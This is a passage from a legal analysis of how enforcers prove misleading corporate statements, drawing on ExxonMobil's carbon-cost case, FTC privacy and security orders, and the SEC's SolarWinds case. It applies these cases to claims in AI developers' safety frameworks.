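In most civil cases, including those that public enforcers bring, the standard is a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely true than not. Courts normally apply the standard to each element separately, so an enforcer can meet it even when the elements are unlikely to all be true. If four independent elements are each 70% likely, for example, the chance that all four are true is only about 24%. This problem is usually smaller in practice because the elements are rarely independent. An email in which an executive admits that a safety claim is false and says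 that customers love it helps prove both falsity and materiality.

The table compares what a public enforcer generally has to prove in a civil case. It includes the Martin Act (New York's securities fraud statute, which the state's attorney general enforces) and contempt (disobeying a court order).

| Regime | Intent | Reliance | Materiality | Standard of proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Section 5 (deception) | Not needed for an order to stop; knowledge needed for some penalties | Not needed | Needed, but often presumed | Preponderance |
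| Typical state consumer protection statute | Usually not needed for an injunction; often needed for some penalties | Usually not needed | Usually needed | Preponderance |
| California's UCL ("fraudulent" branch) | Not needed | Not needed | Part of whether the practice is likely to deceive | Preponderance |
| New York's Martin Act | Not needed | Not needed | Needed, from a reasonable investor's perspective | Preponderance |
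| Federal securities fraud (Section 10(b)) | Intent or, in most courts, recklessness | Not needed by the Securities and Exchange Commission | Needed, from a reasonable investor's perspective | Preponderance |
| Civil contempt of a court order | Not needed | Not needed | Depends on the order's terms | Clear and convincing evidence |

The Martin Act lets New York bring a securities case without proving what executives intended, a considerable advantage over federal law. The attorney general must still prove that a statement was misleading and that it mattered to investors, as she had to in the state's case against ExxonMobil.

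Contempt requires stronger evidence than the other regimes because the court may impose sanctions for disobeying it. The enforcer must show by clear and convincing evidence that a violation is highly probable, but does not have to prove it beyond a reasonable doubt, as in a criminal case. The enforcer often has less to prove, however, because the order already states what the company must do. If a court has ordered a software firm to encrypt all patient records and the firm leaves one database unencrypted, the enforcer does not have to show that this would have mattered to a clinic. The firm can argue that the order was ambiguous or that it could not comply, but good intentions are not a defense.

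## A gap the state failed to prove: New York v. ExxonMobil

New York lost its case against ExxonMobil even though it had millions of pages of the company's documents and, under the Martin Act, did not need to prove intent. The attorney general alleged that ExxonMobil had told investors it applied one cost of carbon in its business planning while using lower figures internally. ExxonMobil did use lower figures than it published in much of its planning. But after a twelve-day trial, Justice Barry Ostrager (2019) ruled in *People v Exxon Mobil Corp* that the published and internal figures measured different things and that no reasonable investor would have cared about the difference.

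At a hearing in August 2018, ExxonMobil's lawyer demanded that the state "put up or shut up", and a state lawyer replied that the state had "smoking gun" evidence, according to Insurance Journal's *New York AG ‘Puts Up,’ Sues Exxon Over Climate Change Disclosures* (2018). The state sued in October.

### Two costs of carbon

Climate policy can hurt an oil company by reducing demand for oil or by making the company pay for the greenhouse gases its own wells and refineries emit. ExxonMobil had a separate measure for each effect.

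ExxonMobil used the proxy cost of carbon to forecast global energy demand. The proxy cost put a price on all the policies governments might adopt, including fuel taxes that motorists pay at the pump. ExxonMobil considered the forecast when choosing the oil and gas prices its planners should assume, so a higher proxy cost should have lowered the revenue the company expected from a project.

ExxonMobil used the greenhouse gas (GHG) cost to forecast a project's expenses. This figure covered only what a government might charge for that project's own emissions. If an oil field emitted one million tons a year, a GHG cost of $40 a ton would add $40 million to its annual expenses. A confidential planning guide gave default figures, which planners could replace if they had better local information.

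ExxonMobil published some of its proxy costs but none of its GHG costs. The table compares the two in dollars per ton of carbon dioxide. The internal figures come from the New York Attorney General's *Complaint* (2018), and the range for developing countries comes from a map in *Exxon Mobil Corporation's Pre-Trial Memorandum* (2019).

| Countries and period | Published proxy cost | Internal default GHG cost |
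| --- | --- | --- |
| Developed, 2010–2011 | $60 in 2030 | $40 in 2030 |
| Developed, 2012 to June 2014 | $60 in 2030, $80 in 2040 | $40 in 2030, no figure for 2040 |
| Developed, after June 2014 | $60 in 2030, $80 in 2040 | Same as the proxy cost from 2030 |
| Developing, until June 2016 | $20–$40 in 2040 for countries such as Brazil and China | None in standard projections |

The gap persisted after June 2014 wherever planners replaced the default. The largest examples were in the oil sands of Alberta, Canada, where production releases a lot of greenhouse gas. A 2015 model for the Kearl project applied a charge of $24.30 a ton to 20% of emissions, an effective rate of $4.86 a ton, and held it flat until 2065. The New York Attorney General (2019) calculated in a post-trial brief that the published figures would have added more than $11.5 billion to Kearl's projected costs, before discounting.

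### The state's evidence

In late 2013, shareholders asked ExxonMobil whether climate regulation could make some of its reserves too expensive to develop. Two groups withdrew formal proposals on the subject after the company agreed to publish reports, which it did in March 2014. In *Managing the Risks*, ExxonMobil described the proxy cost, printed a map of the cost's values, and wrote that its businesses must "include, where appropriate, GHG costs in their economics" when seeking money for investments.

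The state argued that investors would read this sentence as applying the proxy cost, not introducing a second measure. In the same paragraph, ExxonMobil explicitly distinguished the proxy cost from the "social cost of carbon" but not from GHG costs. Its companion report used the term "GHG proxy cost".

The state also had some awkward internal documents and a remark by the chief executive:

- In April 2010, ExxonMobil's greenhouse gas manager wrote that $60 a ton in 2030 was "likely more realistic" than the internal figure of $40. When he suggested a year later that the company might harmonize the figures, a colleague replied that chief executive Rex Tillerson had "seemed happy with the difference previously".
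- Speaker notes for a May 2014 presentation to top executives stated that the company's recent reports had "implied" that it used the published figures when evaluating investments.
- After the June 2014 change, planners tried the higher figures in Alberta and found "massive GHG costs" and "large write-downs" of reserves. Managers then had them use existing local charges instead.
- Tillerson told shareholders in 2016 that climate policies would affect either revenues or costs, and that "we choose to put it in as a cost."

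Outsiders seemed to understand ExxonMobil as the state did. Roger Read, an analyst at Wells Fargo, testified that he "definitely" thought the company applied the published figures to its expenses.

### ExxonMobil's answer

ExxonMobil replied that the proxy cost was higher because it covered more policies. A fuel tax on motorists, for example, reduces demand for gasoline but does not raise an oil field's running costs. The company said it had aligned the figures in 2014 because it expected developed countries to eventually settle on a carbon tax, which would affect both consumers and producers. It argued that the phrase "where appropriate" meant investors should not expect it to use GHG costs uniformly. It also said it had no motive to deceive investors, since underestimating its own costs would only lead it to make bad investments.

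ExxonMobil supported its account with an email that an executive, William Colton, had sent five days before the company published *Managing the Risks*. He asked for more precise wording and replaced "proxy" with "GHG" in the disputed sentence. The email is good evidence that he knew the difference between the two measures and wanted the text to be accurate. But it also suggests that whoever wrote the draft had used "proxy" for both, and investors never saw the correction.

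### The fraud claims the state dropped

The state had also sued for common-law fraud and equitable fraud, both of which the judge wrote require intent and reliance. The state permanently withdrew these claims after the evidence closed. The New York Attorney General explained that a recent law had extended the time limit for the statutory claims, so the fraud claims no longer offered any additional relief. That may be true, but weak evidence of intent would have been another good reason to drop them.

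ExxonMobil objected because it wanted a judgment in its favor on those claims. The judge considered the objection moot because if the state could not prove a material misstatement under statutes that require less, it could not have proved fraud either. He also believed all ten current and former ExxonMobil employees who testified. Those who appeared in person had sworn that they knew of no scheme to mislead investors.

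### Why the judge found no material misstatement

The remaining claims were under the Martin Act and Executive Law section 63(12), which prohibits repeated or persistent fraud and defines fraud nearly as the Martin Act does. Before the first witness testified, the state acknowledged that ExxonMobil used separate calculations for demand and for project costs, so the dispute was about how the company had described them to investors.

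Ostrager held that the company had not portrayed the two measures as the same. It had named both, given no dollar figures for GHG costs, and stated that it did not publish the economic basis of its investment decisions. He thought it would be "manifestly inappropriate" to rule that ExxonMobil should have applied its default figures uniformly, when the company had told planners in its confidential guide to use better information if they had it. He was not troubled by the loose use of terms in internal documents, because different teams had written them.

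On materiality, he asked whether the truth would have significantly changed the "total mix" of information available to a reasonable investor. He concluded that nobody in 2013 to 2016 would have based investment decisions on speculative costs that were decades away and tied to unidentified projects. The state had said it would call investors who had been misled, but in his view it produced none. Read had opened the March 2014 reports about a year late, learned nothing new from them, and rated the shares "outperform" throughout.

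The state's experts did not fill this gap. Eli Bartov presented an event study, which tests whether a share price moved unusually when news came out. ExxonMobil's shares fell 2.14% on the day in January 2016 when the *Los Angeles Times* reported that California was investigating the company over climate risk. But the article was not about the two carbon costs, and news of New York's own investigation two months earlier had caused no significant drop. A share price can also fall on news of an investigation whether or not the company did anything wrong. The results for Bartov's two other dates were not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

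Peter Boukouzis took 27 of ExxonMobil's internal models and replaced the GHG costs with proxy costs. He conceded that he did not understand some of the models, and a planner showed that he had doubled or tripled some results by mistake. At least 19 of the 27 models were not for making investment decisions. In five models, he applied the full proxy cost to all emissions, although ExxonMobil had determined that local rules would tax only a fraction of them. After his changes, the projects still had an average rate of return of 12.7%, so he had not shown that ExxonMobil would have rejected any of them.

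Bartov also testified that ExxonMobil should have written down the value of a gas facility at Mobile Bay in 2015. The company's auditor disagreed. The state put the write-down at $320–478 million, which the judge noted was less than 1% of ExxonMobil's market value.

Anderson (2020), a lawyer for ExxonMobil, told a federal appeals court that the verdict had "exonerated" the company. That is fair for these claims, because the judge found that the disclosures were not misleading, which is a stronger finding than that the state had failed to prove its case. The judge also said that he was not absolving ExxonMobil of responsibility for contributing to climate change.

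### Problems with the ruling

The judge had good reasons to reject the expert evidence, but his reading of the disclosures is less convincing. In a footnote, he found that Tillerson's 2016 remark "easily" fitted his testimony at trial. It doesn't fit easily, because ExxonMobil argued that the proxy cost affected projected revenues through oil and gas prices, whereas Tillerson in 2016 had contrasted revenues with costs and chosen costs.

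The judge also found that no witness supported the state's theory that ExxonMobil had aligned its figures because the reports were unclear. He did not discuss the speaker notes, which listed what the reports implied as one reason for the change. Notes written at the time are usually better evidence of a reason than testimony from the company's own staff five years later. However, managers had been considering the change for about four years before the reports came out, which supports the judge's finding.

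His argument about materiality is partly circular. He reasoned that investors could not see ExxonMobil's internal models, so departures from the published figures could not have changed the information available to them. But investors can never see a practice that a company conceals. Under the test he had quoted, materiality depends on whether they would have cared if they had known.

He acknowledged in another footnote that Read had apparently misunderstood how ExxonMobil used the proxy cost, but thought the mistake should not have affected Read's view of the shares. Read's testimony therefore helped the state show that ExxonMobil had misled someone, but made it harder to show that this mattered. According to the New York Attorney General, Read also called the use of carbon costs in expenses "important", because a company has more control over its costs than over demand.

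A federal court in Texas had been more receptive in *Ramirez v. Exxon Mobil Corp.* (2018), where it thought a reasonable investor would probably find it significant if ExxonMobil had used a lower proxy cost than it disclosed. But that court was considering allegations, while the New York judge had heard the evidence. His conclusion about materiality is defensible on that evidence, and it was enough by itself to decide the case for ExxonMobil.

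### Lessons for proof

The state would probably have done better to focus only on GHG costs, comparing what ExxonMobil published about them with how it applied them. Much of its case instead compared the company's statements about the proxy cost with its use of GHG costs, which let ExxonMobil answer that the two were supposed to differ. In *Managing the Risks*, ExxonMobil wrote that all significant proposed projects included its "best assessment" of the cost of potential regulations. But some of its Alberta models assumed that existing charges would stay flat for decades, although the company expected climate policy to tighten.

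The state did raise this point. The judge answered that if the projections proved wrong, the actual costs would appear in later accounts, but that does not address whether the 2014 statement was accurate. Tillerson gave ExxonMobil a better answer when he testified that Alberta's government did not want to put the oil sands out of business. But if the dispute had been confined to one measure, the company would have had to defend flat charges as its best assessment, preferably with records from the time.

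An enforcer also needs to establish what a technical term meant when the company used it, and this problem could easily arise with the terms in an AI safety framework. New York called both sets of figures "proxy costs" in its complaint but could not maintain that position at trial. Documents from before the dispute can show what employees meant by a term, but the enforcer needs separate evidence of what readers understood. New York had some evidence of both kinds. In 2008, for example, ExxonMobil's planning manager referred to the published figure as the "GHG cost", and the company's outside auditor later used the two terms interchangeably.

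Finally, the enforcer should find someone to whom the difference mattered, even if the statute does not require reliance. New York had a June 2014 email in which ExxonMobil's head of investor relations reported that "real investors" valued its climate disclosures. This is hard to reconcile with the judge's view that investors had essentially ignored the reports. But like Kraft's survey about calcium, the email showed interest in the general subject, not in the allegedly false part.

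Natasha Lamb of Arjuna Capital, which had withdrawn one of the shareholder proposals, came closer. She testified that it would have been "very material" to know that ExxonMobil applied the published figures only to demand. But she did not invest in ExxonMobil or recommend its shares, and the judge considered her biased against the company. She also testified that ExxonMobil had published the reports in good faith. The state had alleged that Vanguard, ExxonMobil's largest shareholder, rated the company's climate risk as "low" because of its claims about the proxy cost. Testimony from a Vanguard fund manager who would have voted differently or sold shares would have been much more persuasive.

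## Privacy and security promises checked against internal practice

ExxonMobil persuaded a judge that its investors would not have cared how it calculated carbon costs, but a company that stores passwords and credit card numbers would struggle to argue that its customers don't care how it protects that data. Privacy and security cases are also the closest match to a dispute over an AI safety framework, because in both the company describes controls inside its own systems. Outsiders mostly cannot see these controls, which could be missing for years without anything visibly going wrong. For example, customers can't check which employees can open a database, and the public can't check who has access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) or whether staff finished a safety test before release.

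The comparison with AI safety frameworks is limited because security engineers broadly agree on what encryption or access control means, while AI developers still disagree about how to test for dangerous capabilities. An enforcer would therefore find these cases easiest to apply to the security promises in a safety framework.

### Microsoft Passport: no breach needed

Microsoft launched Passport in 1999 to let people sign in to many websites with one name and password. An add-on, Passport Wallet, stored their credit card details. Microsoft told users that Passport "achieves a high level of Web Security". The FTC began investigating after a group of consumer organizations led by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) complained to it in July 2001.

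According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Microsoft Corporation* (2002), Microsoft had implied that it took reasonable and appropriate measures to protect personal information. The FTC alleged that the company had in fact failed to implement and document reasonable procedures to:

- prevent unauthorized access to Passport;
- detect unauthorized access;
- monitor the system for vulnerabilities;
- keep enough records to audit its security and investigate problems.

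The FTC did not allege that anyone had stolen data. Its chairman, Timothy Muris, said in the settlement announcement, "Even absent known security breaches, we will not wait to act." Passport may have been breached, since EPIC wrote that there had been several breaches at Microsoft after EPIC's complaint, some of them involving Passport. But the FTC thought it could act without proving a breach, because a false claim about security misleads people when they choose the service. An enforcer could likewise challenge a false claim about an AI developer's safeguards before a model had hurt anyone.

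The FTC's reading of the advertising is more debatable. "High level" sounds like puffery, and the agency had to interpret the phrase as a claim about reasonable measures before testing it. Microsoft also had a decent defense. In an interview Microsoft published, its general counsel, Brad Smith, said that Passport's security had been reasonable by industry standards, but that what was reasonable in 1999 no longer was. Experts could have argued at length about whether the security was reasonable.

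In its other charges, the FTC compared more definite statements with how the software worked. Microsoft had described in detail the information Passport collected, but allegedly left out a temporary record of the sites each user signed in to, which support staff could link to the user's name. It had advertised Wallet purchases as safer, although most customers got identical security without Wallet. It had promised parents control over their children's information through a service called Kids Passport, but a child could edit some of that information after the parent set up the account.

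Microsoft settled without paying a fine. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2002) explains that for 20 years the company had to maintain a written security program and have an independent professional certify that it worked. The order turned an advertising phrase into duties that the FTC could check. By March 2004, FTC staff had already investigated possible violations of the order, according to a letter from the FTC (2004).

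### Gateway Learning and retroactive changes

Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading program, promised on its website not to "sell, rent or loan" customers' personal information without their explicit consent. Swartz reports in *Company fined for renting out customer data* that the company then rented marketers a list that included names, addresses, phone numbers, and the ages and sexes of children. According to LISNews, a *Washington Post* reporter noticed an advertisement in a trade publication offering the list for $95 per 1,000 names.

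On June 20, 2003, Gateway posted a new privacy policy that permitted sharing customer information, and applied it to information collected under the old policy. The FTC treated rentals of customer information that contradicted the old policy as ordinary deception. Rentals after the change were harder to classify because they matched the posted policy, but the FTC called the retroactive change unfair. Customers who had given their details under the old policy had little reason to revisit the website and learn of the change. According to ClickZ's *"Hooked on Phonics" Firm Settles FTC Privacy Charges*, Gateway had also promised them a chance to opt out if the policy changed.

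The injury was small and, according to the FTC (2004), included unwanted direct mail. A court might have doubted that this was "substantial", although the agency's unfairness policy allows a small harm to many people to count. Gateway gave up the $4,600 it had earned from the rentals. The FTC's order also prohibited the company from sharing information collected before June 20, 2003, unless the customer actively agreed.

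This was the FTC's first case about a material change to a privacy policy. The agency believes a company can set new terms for information it collects after the change, but needs consent to apply them to information it already holds. That reasoning depends on customers having given the company something in exchange for the old promise, so it is hard to apply to changes to AI safety frameworks.

### Google, Safari and the advertising code

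Advertising companies use cookies, small files stored by a web browser, to recognize a person across websites. Apple's Safari browser blocked most of these cookies by default. Google offered other users a way to opt out of its tracking, but told Safari users that leaving the default settings alone "effectively accomplishes the same thing".

In February 2012, Jonathan Mayer, a graduate student at Stanford, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Google was bypassing Safari's block on third-party cookies. Safari made an exception for companies to which the user had submitted a form, so Google's code submitted an invisible form. Safari then accepted a temporary cookie from Google's advertising network, and after that it accepted others from the network, including the tracking cookie.

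Because this happened in users' own browsers, a researcher could record it without a subpoena. The recording could not show why Google had done it. Google said it had wanted to offer personalized features to signed-in users and had not anticipated that tracking cookies would follow. It also objected that the FTC was relying on a 2009 help page, written before Apple changed how Safari handled cookies. The statement may therefore have been true when Google wrote it. But Google was still publishing it in 2011 and 2012, and users who relied on it then were still misled. An AI developer could easily make the same mistake by changing its testing process and forgetting to update a web page that describes the old one.

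The FTC also charged that Google had falsely claimed to follow the self-regulatory code of the Network Advertising Initiative, a trade association whose members must disclose how they collect and use data. It alleged that Google had broken the code by giving Safari users false information. This charge added little to the proof, since both charges relied on the same cookies, but it matters because it treats a claim to follow an outside code as something an enforcer can test. An AI developer makes a similar claim when it says it honors the commitments made in Seoul in 2024.

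The FTC could bring both charges as violations of an order from 2011, when Google settled a case about its social network Buzz by agreeing not to misrepresent its privacy practices or its compliance with privacy programs. Google paid $22.5 million to settle the Safari charges but denied violating the order. One commissioner dissented because the FTC accepted that denial. A federal judge approved the settlement, but she had to decide whether its terms were fair and reasonable, a much easier question than whether Google had broken the law.

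### Zoom and the meaning of "end-to-end"

The FTC's case against Zoom, which it announced in November 2020, shows how three claims about encryption can require three kinds of evidence.

Zoom had said that it protected meetings with end-to-end encryption. When *The Intercept* asked about this in March 2020, Zoom said that such encryption was not possible for its video meetings. It had apparently been using the phrase for encryption between its own "end points", which could include its servers, and it later acknowledged that this differed from the accepted definition. Under that definition, the company running the service cannot decrypt the content. Because the phrase already had a common meaning, the FTC had a much easier job than New York, which had struggled to show what ExxonMobil's readers understood by "proxy cost".

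Zoom had also advertised 256-bit encryption. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, examined the app's traffic and found weaker 128-bit encryption. Anyone with the right skills could have checked this claim from outside the company.

Zoom told customers that it encrypted recordings as soon as a meeting ended. The FTC alleged that Zoom kept some recordings unencrypted on its servers for up to 60 days before moving them to secure storage. An outsider would have had great difficulty discovering this, and would have similar difficulty checking most of the promises in an AI safety framework.

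The settlement, which became final in early 2021, required Zoom to run a security program, undergo outside assessments every two years and stop misrepresenting its security. Zoom paid the FTC nothing. The two commissioners who voted against the settlement objected that it did nothing for customers who had paid for the service because of the false claims. Zoom later paid $85 million to settle private lawsuits over its privacy and security practices.

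### How much authority a consent order has

None of these four cases produced a ruling that the company had broken the law, and most of the FTC's privacy and security cases ended the same way. This is a serious objection to relying on such cases. The agency can issue a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company violated the law, which is well short of proof. The company may then settle because a lawsuit would cost more than the order, especially when the order costs as little as Microsoft's did.

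American law accordingly gives consent orders little weight against anyone who did not sign them. The US Supreme Court wrote in *United States v. E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Co.* (1961) that negotiated settlements "cannot be persuasively cited in a litigation context". The Federal Trade Commission Act lets the FTC seek penalties from a company that knowingly does what the agency has condemned in an order against someone else, but not if that order was a consent order. The FTC also reads its consent orders narrowly. When someone asked whether the Gateway order changed the rules for financial institutions, the FTC (2004) replied that the order did not interpret the separate statute on financial privacy, because the agency had never accused Gateway of violating that statute.

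When companies have fought, the results have been mixed:

- In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court agreed that the agency could treat poor data security as unfair. It thought earlier consent orders were of little use in telling a hotel company what the law required, but that the FTC's complaints in those cases could help.
- In *FTC v. D-Link* (2017), a trial judge dismissed an unfairness claim against a maker of routers and cameras because the FTC had not identified anyone whose data had been exposed. He let several deception claims continue.
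- In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), another appeals court threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to maintain a "reasonably designed" security program, because the order was too vague to enforce. Microsoft had accepted very similar language in 2002.

*D-Link* gives some support to the idea behind the Passport case, that a false security claim can be deceptive even if no breach occurs. *LabMD* shows that a remedy can stay in use for years only because nobody has challenged it.

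The legal scholars Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argued in 2014 that the FTC's settlements work somewhat like case law, because lawyers study them to advise clients and the agency tries to be consistent. This describes companies' behavior well, but it doesn't help an enforcer whose opponent refuses to settle. A consent order is strong authority against the company that signed it, and the FTC has penalized both Facebook and Twitter for violating theirs. Against another company, it is mainly evidence of which cases the agency is willing to bring and what terms it might accept.

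### SolarWinds and its Security Statement

In its case against SolarWinds, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) came closer to getting a court to rule on a promise about internal controls. SolarWinds sells Orion, software that organizations use to manage their computer networks. In late 2020, customers discovered that government-backed hackers had inserted malicious code into Orion. The SEC sued the company and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, in October 2023.

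The most important document was the Security Statement, which SolarWinds had published on its website for customers in late 2017. It said that the company granted access to sensitive data on a "need-to-know / least privilege necessary basis", meaning that employees got only the access their jobs required. It also said that SolarWinds enforced complex passwords containing letters and numbers, monitored its network, developed software securely, and followed the NIST Cybersecurity Framework.

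The SEC quoted internal documents that seemed to contradict this:

- In 2018, an engineer warned that the company's arrangements for remote access were "not very secure" and that an intruder could do a great deal before anyone noticed.
- In presentations in 2018 and 2019, Brown described access to critical systems and data as "inappropriate".
- In November 2019, an outside researcher told the company that the password to one of its servers was publicly available. The password was "solarwinds123", which does contain letters and numbers.
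- A 2019 internal review found that SolarWinds had practices in place for only 21 of 325 security controls.

Brown's presentations are the best of this evidence because they address the same subject as the published sentence. The figure of 21 out of 325 is less damning than it looks, because those controls came from a demanding federal program for cloud services and SolarWinds had not told customers that it met them. An enforcer who holds a company to a stricter standard than the one it published repeats New York's mistake of comparing two different measures.

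### Which claims survived in July 2024

SolarWinds asked the court to dismiss the case before the two sides exchanged evidence, so Judge Paul Engelmayer took the allegations as true, as the court did in the Coca-Cola case. On July 18, 2024, he let the fraud claims over the Security Statement continue and dismissed most of the other claims.

| What the SEC challenged | Result | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
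| The Security Statement | Survived | SolarWinds described specific controls that its internal documents allegedly contradicted |
| Press releases, blog posts and podcasts | Dismissed | General praise of the company's security was puffery |
| Risk warnings in securities filings | Dismissed | SolarWinds had warned investors about cyberattacks in sufficiently stark terms |
| Reports to investors just after the attack | Dismissed | The SEC relied on hindsight about an attack the company had only just discovered |
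| Internal accounting controls | Dismissed | The statute covers financial accounting, not cybersecurity |
| Procedures for deciding what to disclose | Dismissed | Mistakes in classifying two incidents did not show that the procedures were inadequate |

The judge focused on access controls and passwords, where he thought the SEC had plausibly alleged "flat falsehoods". SolarWinds argued that it had written the Security Statement for customers, not investors. The judge answered that investors could read the public website too, and that security was central to a company whose customers depended on it. The holding is useful to anyone suing over a technical document that a company says it wrote for specialists.

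He drew the line between fact and puffery sensibly. No investor could test Brown's claim in blog posts that the company practiced "heavy-duty hygiene", but someone can check the company's records to see whether employees had only the access they needed.

### What the evidence showed afterwards

After the ruling, each side obtained the other's evidence, and the SEC's case began to look weaker. In April 2025, SolarWinds asked the judge to decide the case without a trial. MLex's *SolarWinds moves for judgment against US SEC claims over cyberattack* (2025) quotes the company's argument that the SEC "now admits that SolarWinds routinely implemented each of the challenged policies". This is SolarWinds' own description of a joint list of undisputed facts, so it may be slanted in the company's favor. If it is accurate, the two sides no longer disagreed about whether the controls existed, only about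 how often they had failed, and a statement about normal practice can be true despite quite a few failures.

The SEC still had the internal documents. MLex's *US SEC opposes SolarWinds' motion for summary judgment* (2025) reports the agency's reply that a jury should decide whether to believe a defendant who called his own incriminating words "hyperbole". He could have been exaggerating, since security staff often have to compete for money, and a presentation that asks for a bigger budget will probably emphasize whatever is going badly. Access lists and system settings from the time would be more reliable evidence of what employees could open.

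Latham & Watkins (2025), the law firm that defended SolarWinds, made a broader objection. It accused the SEC of frightening security professionals by searching through routine messages among IT staff and treating discussions of risk as admissions of fraud. The firm was hardly neutral, but a similar worry arose over Meta's internal research, and it applies at least as much to AI developers, who pay people to look for ways their models could be dangerous. The best protection for such staff is to distinguish lists of risks, which any well-run company will have plenty of, from reports that a published control is missing. When a company receives such a report, it should fix the control or correct the statement.

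### The SEC withdraws

The two sides told the court in July 2025 that they had agreed to settle, subject to a vote by the SEC's commissioners. On November 20, the SEC dropped the case instead. McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) notes that the parties did not explain what had changed. SolarWinds and Brown paid nothing and gave up any claim to recover their legal fees from the government. The dismissal was "with prejudice", so the SEC cannot sue them again over the same conduct.

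The SEC's *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025) mentions the July 2024 ruling and the agency's discretion, and adds that the decision to dismiss does not necessarily reflect the agency's position on any other case. The ruling cannot fully explain the dismissal, because the SEC kept litigating for 16 months after it. The agency's leadership had also changed since it sued.

The remaining claims also had weaknesses. Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds* notes that Brown had not drafted the Security Statement, and that SolarWinds had published it nearly a year before it sold shares to the public. The company left the statement on its website after investors could buy the shares, which weakens the second point. But the SEC would still have had to prove that the defendants were at least negligent and that investors cared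 about the statement. Morrison Foerster expects the agency to hesitate before bringing another fraud case over a document that isn't normally important to investors.

These difficulties came largely from using securities law. The FTC could have avoided them by treating the Security Statement as an ordinary claim to customers, as it did with Schein's brochures.

### What the ruling is still worth

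Engelmayer's decision remains a published opinion, because dropping a case does not erase its rulings. Other judges may follow its reasoning but do not have to, since a federal trial court's decision does not bind other courts and no appeals court reviewed this one. The judge decided that the SEC's allegations would amount to fraud if true, but the agency dropped the case before trying to prove them, so the opinion is not evidence that SolarWinds misled anyone.

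The ruling is therefore most useful at the start of a lawsuit, when a company argues that its statement was too vague, too technical or too remote from investors to support a claim. If an AI developer says that it gives access to model weights only to employees who need it, its statement closely resembles the one the court allowed to support a claim. A developer that says only that it takes security extremely seriously can cite the same ruling in its defense.

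## Penalties, court orders and the counting of violations

Even if the FTC proves that an AI developer falsely claimed to test every model before release, it usually can't fine the developer, because Section 5 sets no penalty for a first deception. The main exceptions are for breaking an FTC rule and for knowingly repeating conduct condemned in an earlier contested case. The agency can order the developer to stop, and can seek penalties if the developer disobeys.

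State attorneys general can often seek penalties for a first deception. Many state statutes set a maximum penalty per violation, so the total depends heavily on what the court counts as a violation.

### What the FTC lost in AMG Capital

For years, the FTC worked around this gap by asking courts for restitution, which returns customers' losses, or disgorgement, which takes away the wrongdoer's gains. It relied on Section 13(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which lets it go directly to a federal court for a "permanent injunction". Section 13(b) was its main way of getting money for first-time violations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021).

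A trial court used Section 13(b) to order the payday lender Scott Tucker to pay $1.27 billion, but the US Supreme Court unanimously reversed. The opinion's official summary, in Justia's *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021), explains that an injunction governs future conduct and does not include repayment for past conduct. Section 19 already allowed repayment under certain conditions, and the Court doubted that Congress would have written those conditions if the FTC could avoid them by using Section 13(b).

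For an ordinary deception, the FTC must now issue a final order through its own administrative process before it asks a court for repayment under Section 19. It must also show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A developer that made an honest mistake about its testing could therefore lose the deception case but still keep its customers' money. The FTC's suit against Volkswagen relied on Section 13(b), so a company in the same position today would have less reason to offer the agency a $10 billion settlement.

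### Facebook's 2012 order

An FTC order changes this because each later violation can carry a penalty.

Facebook had told users that they could limit their posts and profile information to friends. The FTC alleged that apps used by those friends could collect the information anyway. Facebook settled, and the resulting order took effect in August 2012. The order prohibited Facebook from misrepresenting how much control users had over their information or who could get it. It also required Facebook to run a reasonable privacy program and have an outside professional assess it every two years.

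In July 2019, the government alleged that Facebook had gone back to much the same practice. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) relied on several kinds of evidence:

- Copies of the privacy settings page showed that Facebook had removed a warning about apps roughly four months after the order took effect.
- Facebook announced in April 2014 that apps would lose access to data about users' friends. Existing apps kept it for another year, and more than two dozen favored developers kept it for longer, in some cases until June 2018.
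- An internal audit in 2013 found that one app had made more than 450 million requests for data, about 33 times its number of monthly users.
- Internal documents showed that Facebook had considered whether developers spent at least $250,000 on mobile advertising when deciding whether to cut off their access.

A user with old screenshots could have proved the first point, but the others required access to Facebook's records. The advertising threshold mattered mainly to the charge that the privacy program was unreasonable, because a company that enforces its rules less strictly against its best customers isn't relying on those rules to protect users.

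Facebook paid $5 billion to settle the case, although Courthouse News reports that it admitted no wrongdoing. The government had claimed up to $42,530 for each misrepresentation, so the settlement equals the maximum penalty for about 117,600 misrepresentations. But the complaint also alleged that tens of millions of Americans had relied on the misleading settings and statements. Counting a violation for each of those people would have produced a maximum of hundreds of billions of dollars. Because Facebook settled, no court had to decide whether to count violations by the number of misrepresentations or by the number of people who relied on them.

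The FTC approved the settlement by three votes to two. Commissioner Rohit Chopra objected that it left Facebook's financial incentives largely unchanged. His concern is reasonable, because the $5 billion penalty was only about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue. When the FTC defended the settlement in court, it compared the amount to the $5.5 billion civil penalty for the Deepwater Horizon oil spill.

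### Twitter's 2011 order

Twitter had said it used administrative, physical and electronic measures to protect users' information. In 2009, intruders twice gained administrative control of its systems, once after guessing an employee's weak password. The FTC's 2011 order barred Twitter from misrepresenting how it protected the privacy and security of users' nonpublic information.

The later violation involved Twitter's own use of data rather than intruders. From 2013 to 2019, Twitter asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts, then let advertisers use them to target advertisements. More than 140 million users provided this information. Twitter itself disclosed the practice in October 2019 and called it inadvertent, so the government mainly had to compare what Twitter had told users with how its advertising system worked. In May 2022, Twitter agreed to pay $150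 million, or about $1 for each of those users.

Facebook also used security phone numbers for advertising, but the FTC (2019) charged this as a new deception under Section 5, separate from the violations of the order. The government charged Twitter with violating an existing order, which made penalties available. An order written after one security failure can therefore cover quite different conduct if its ban on misrepresentation is broad enough.

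### How California courts count violations

Under the UCL, a court must impose a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation, but the statute does not define a violation. California's false advertising statute has the same maximum, and the state can collect under both for the same statement.

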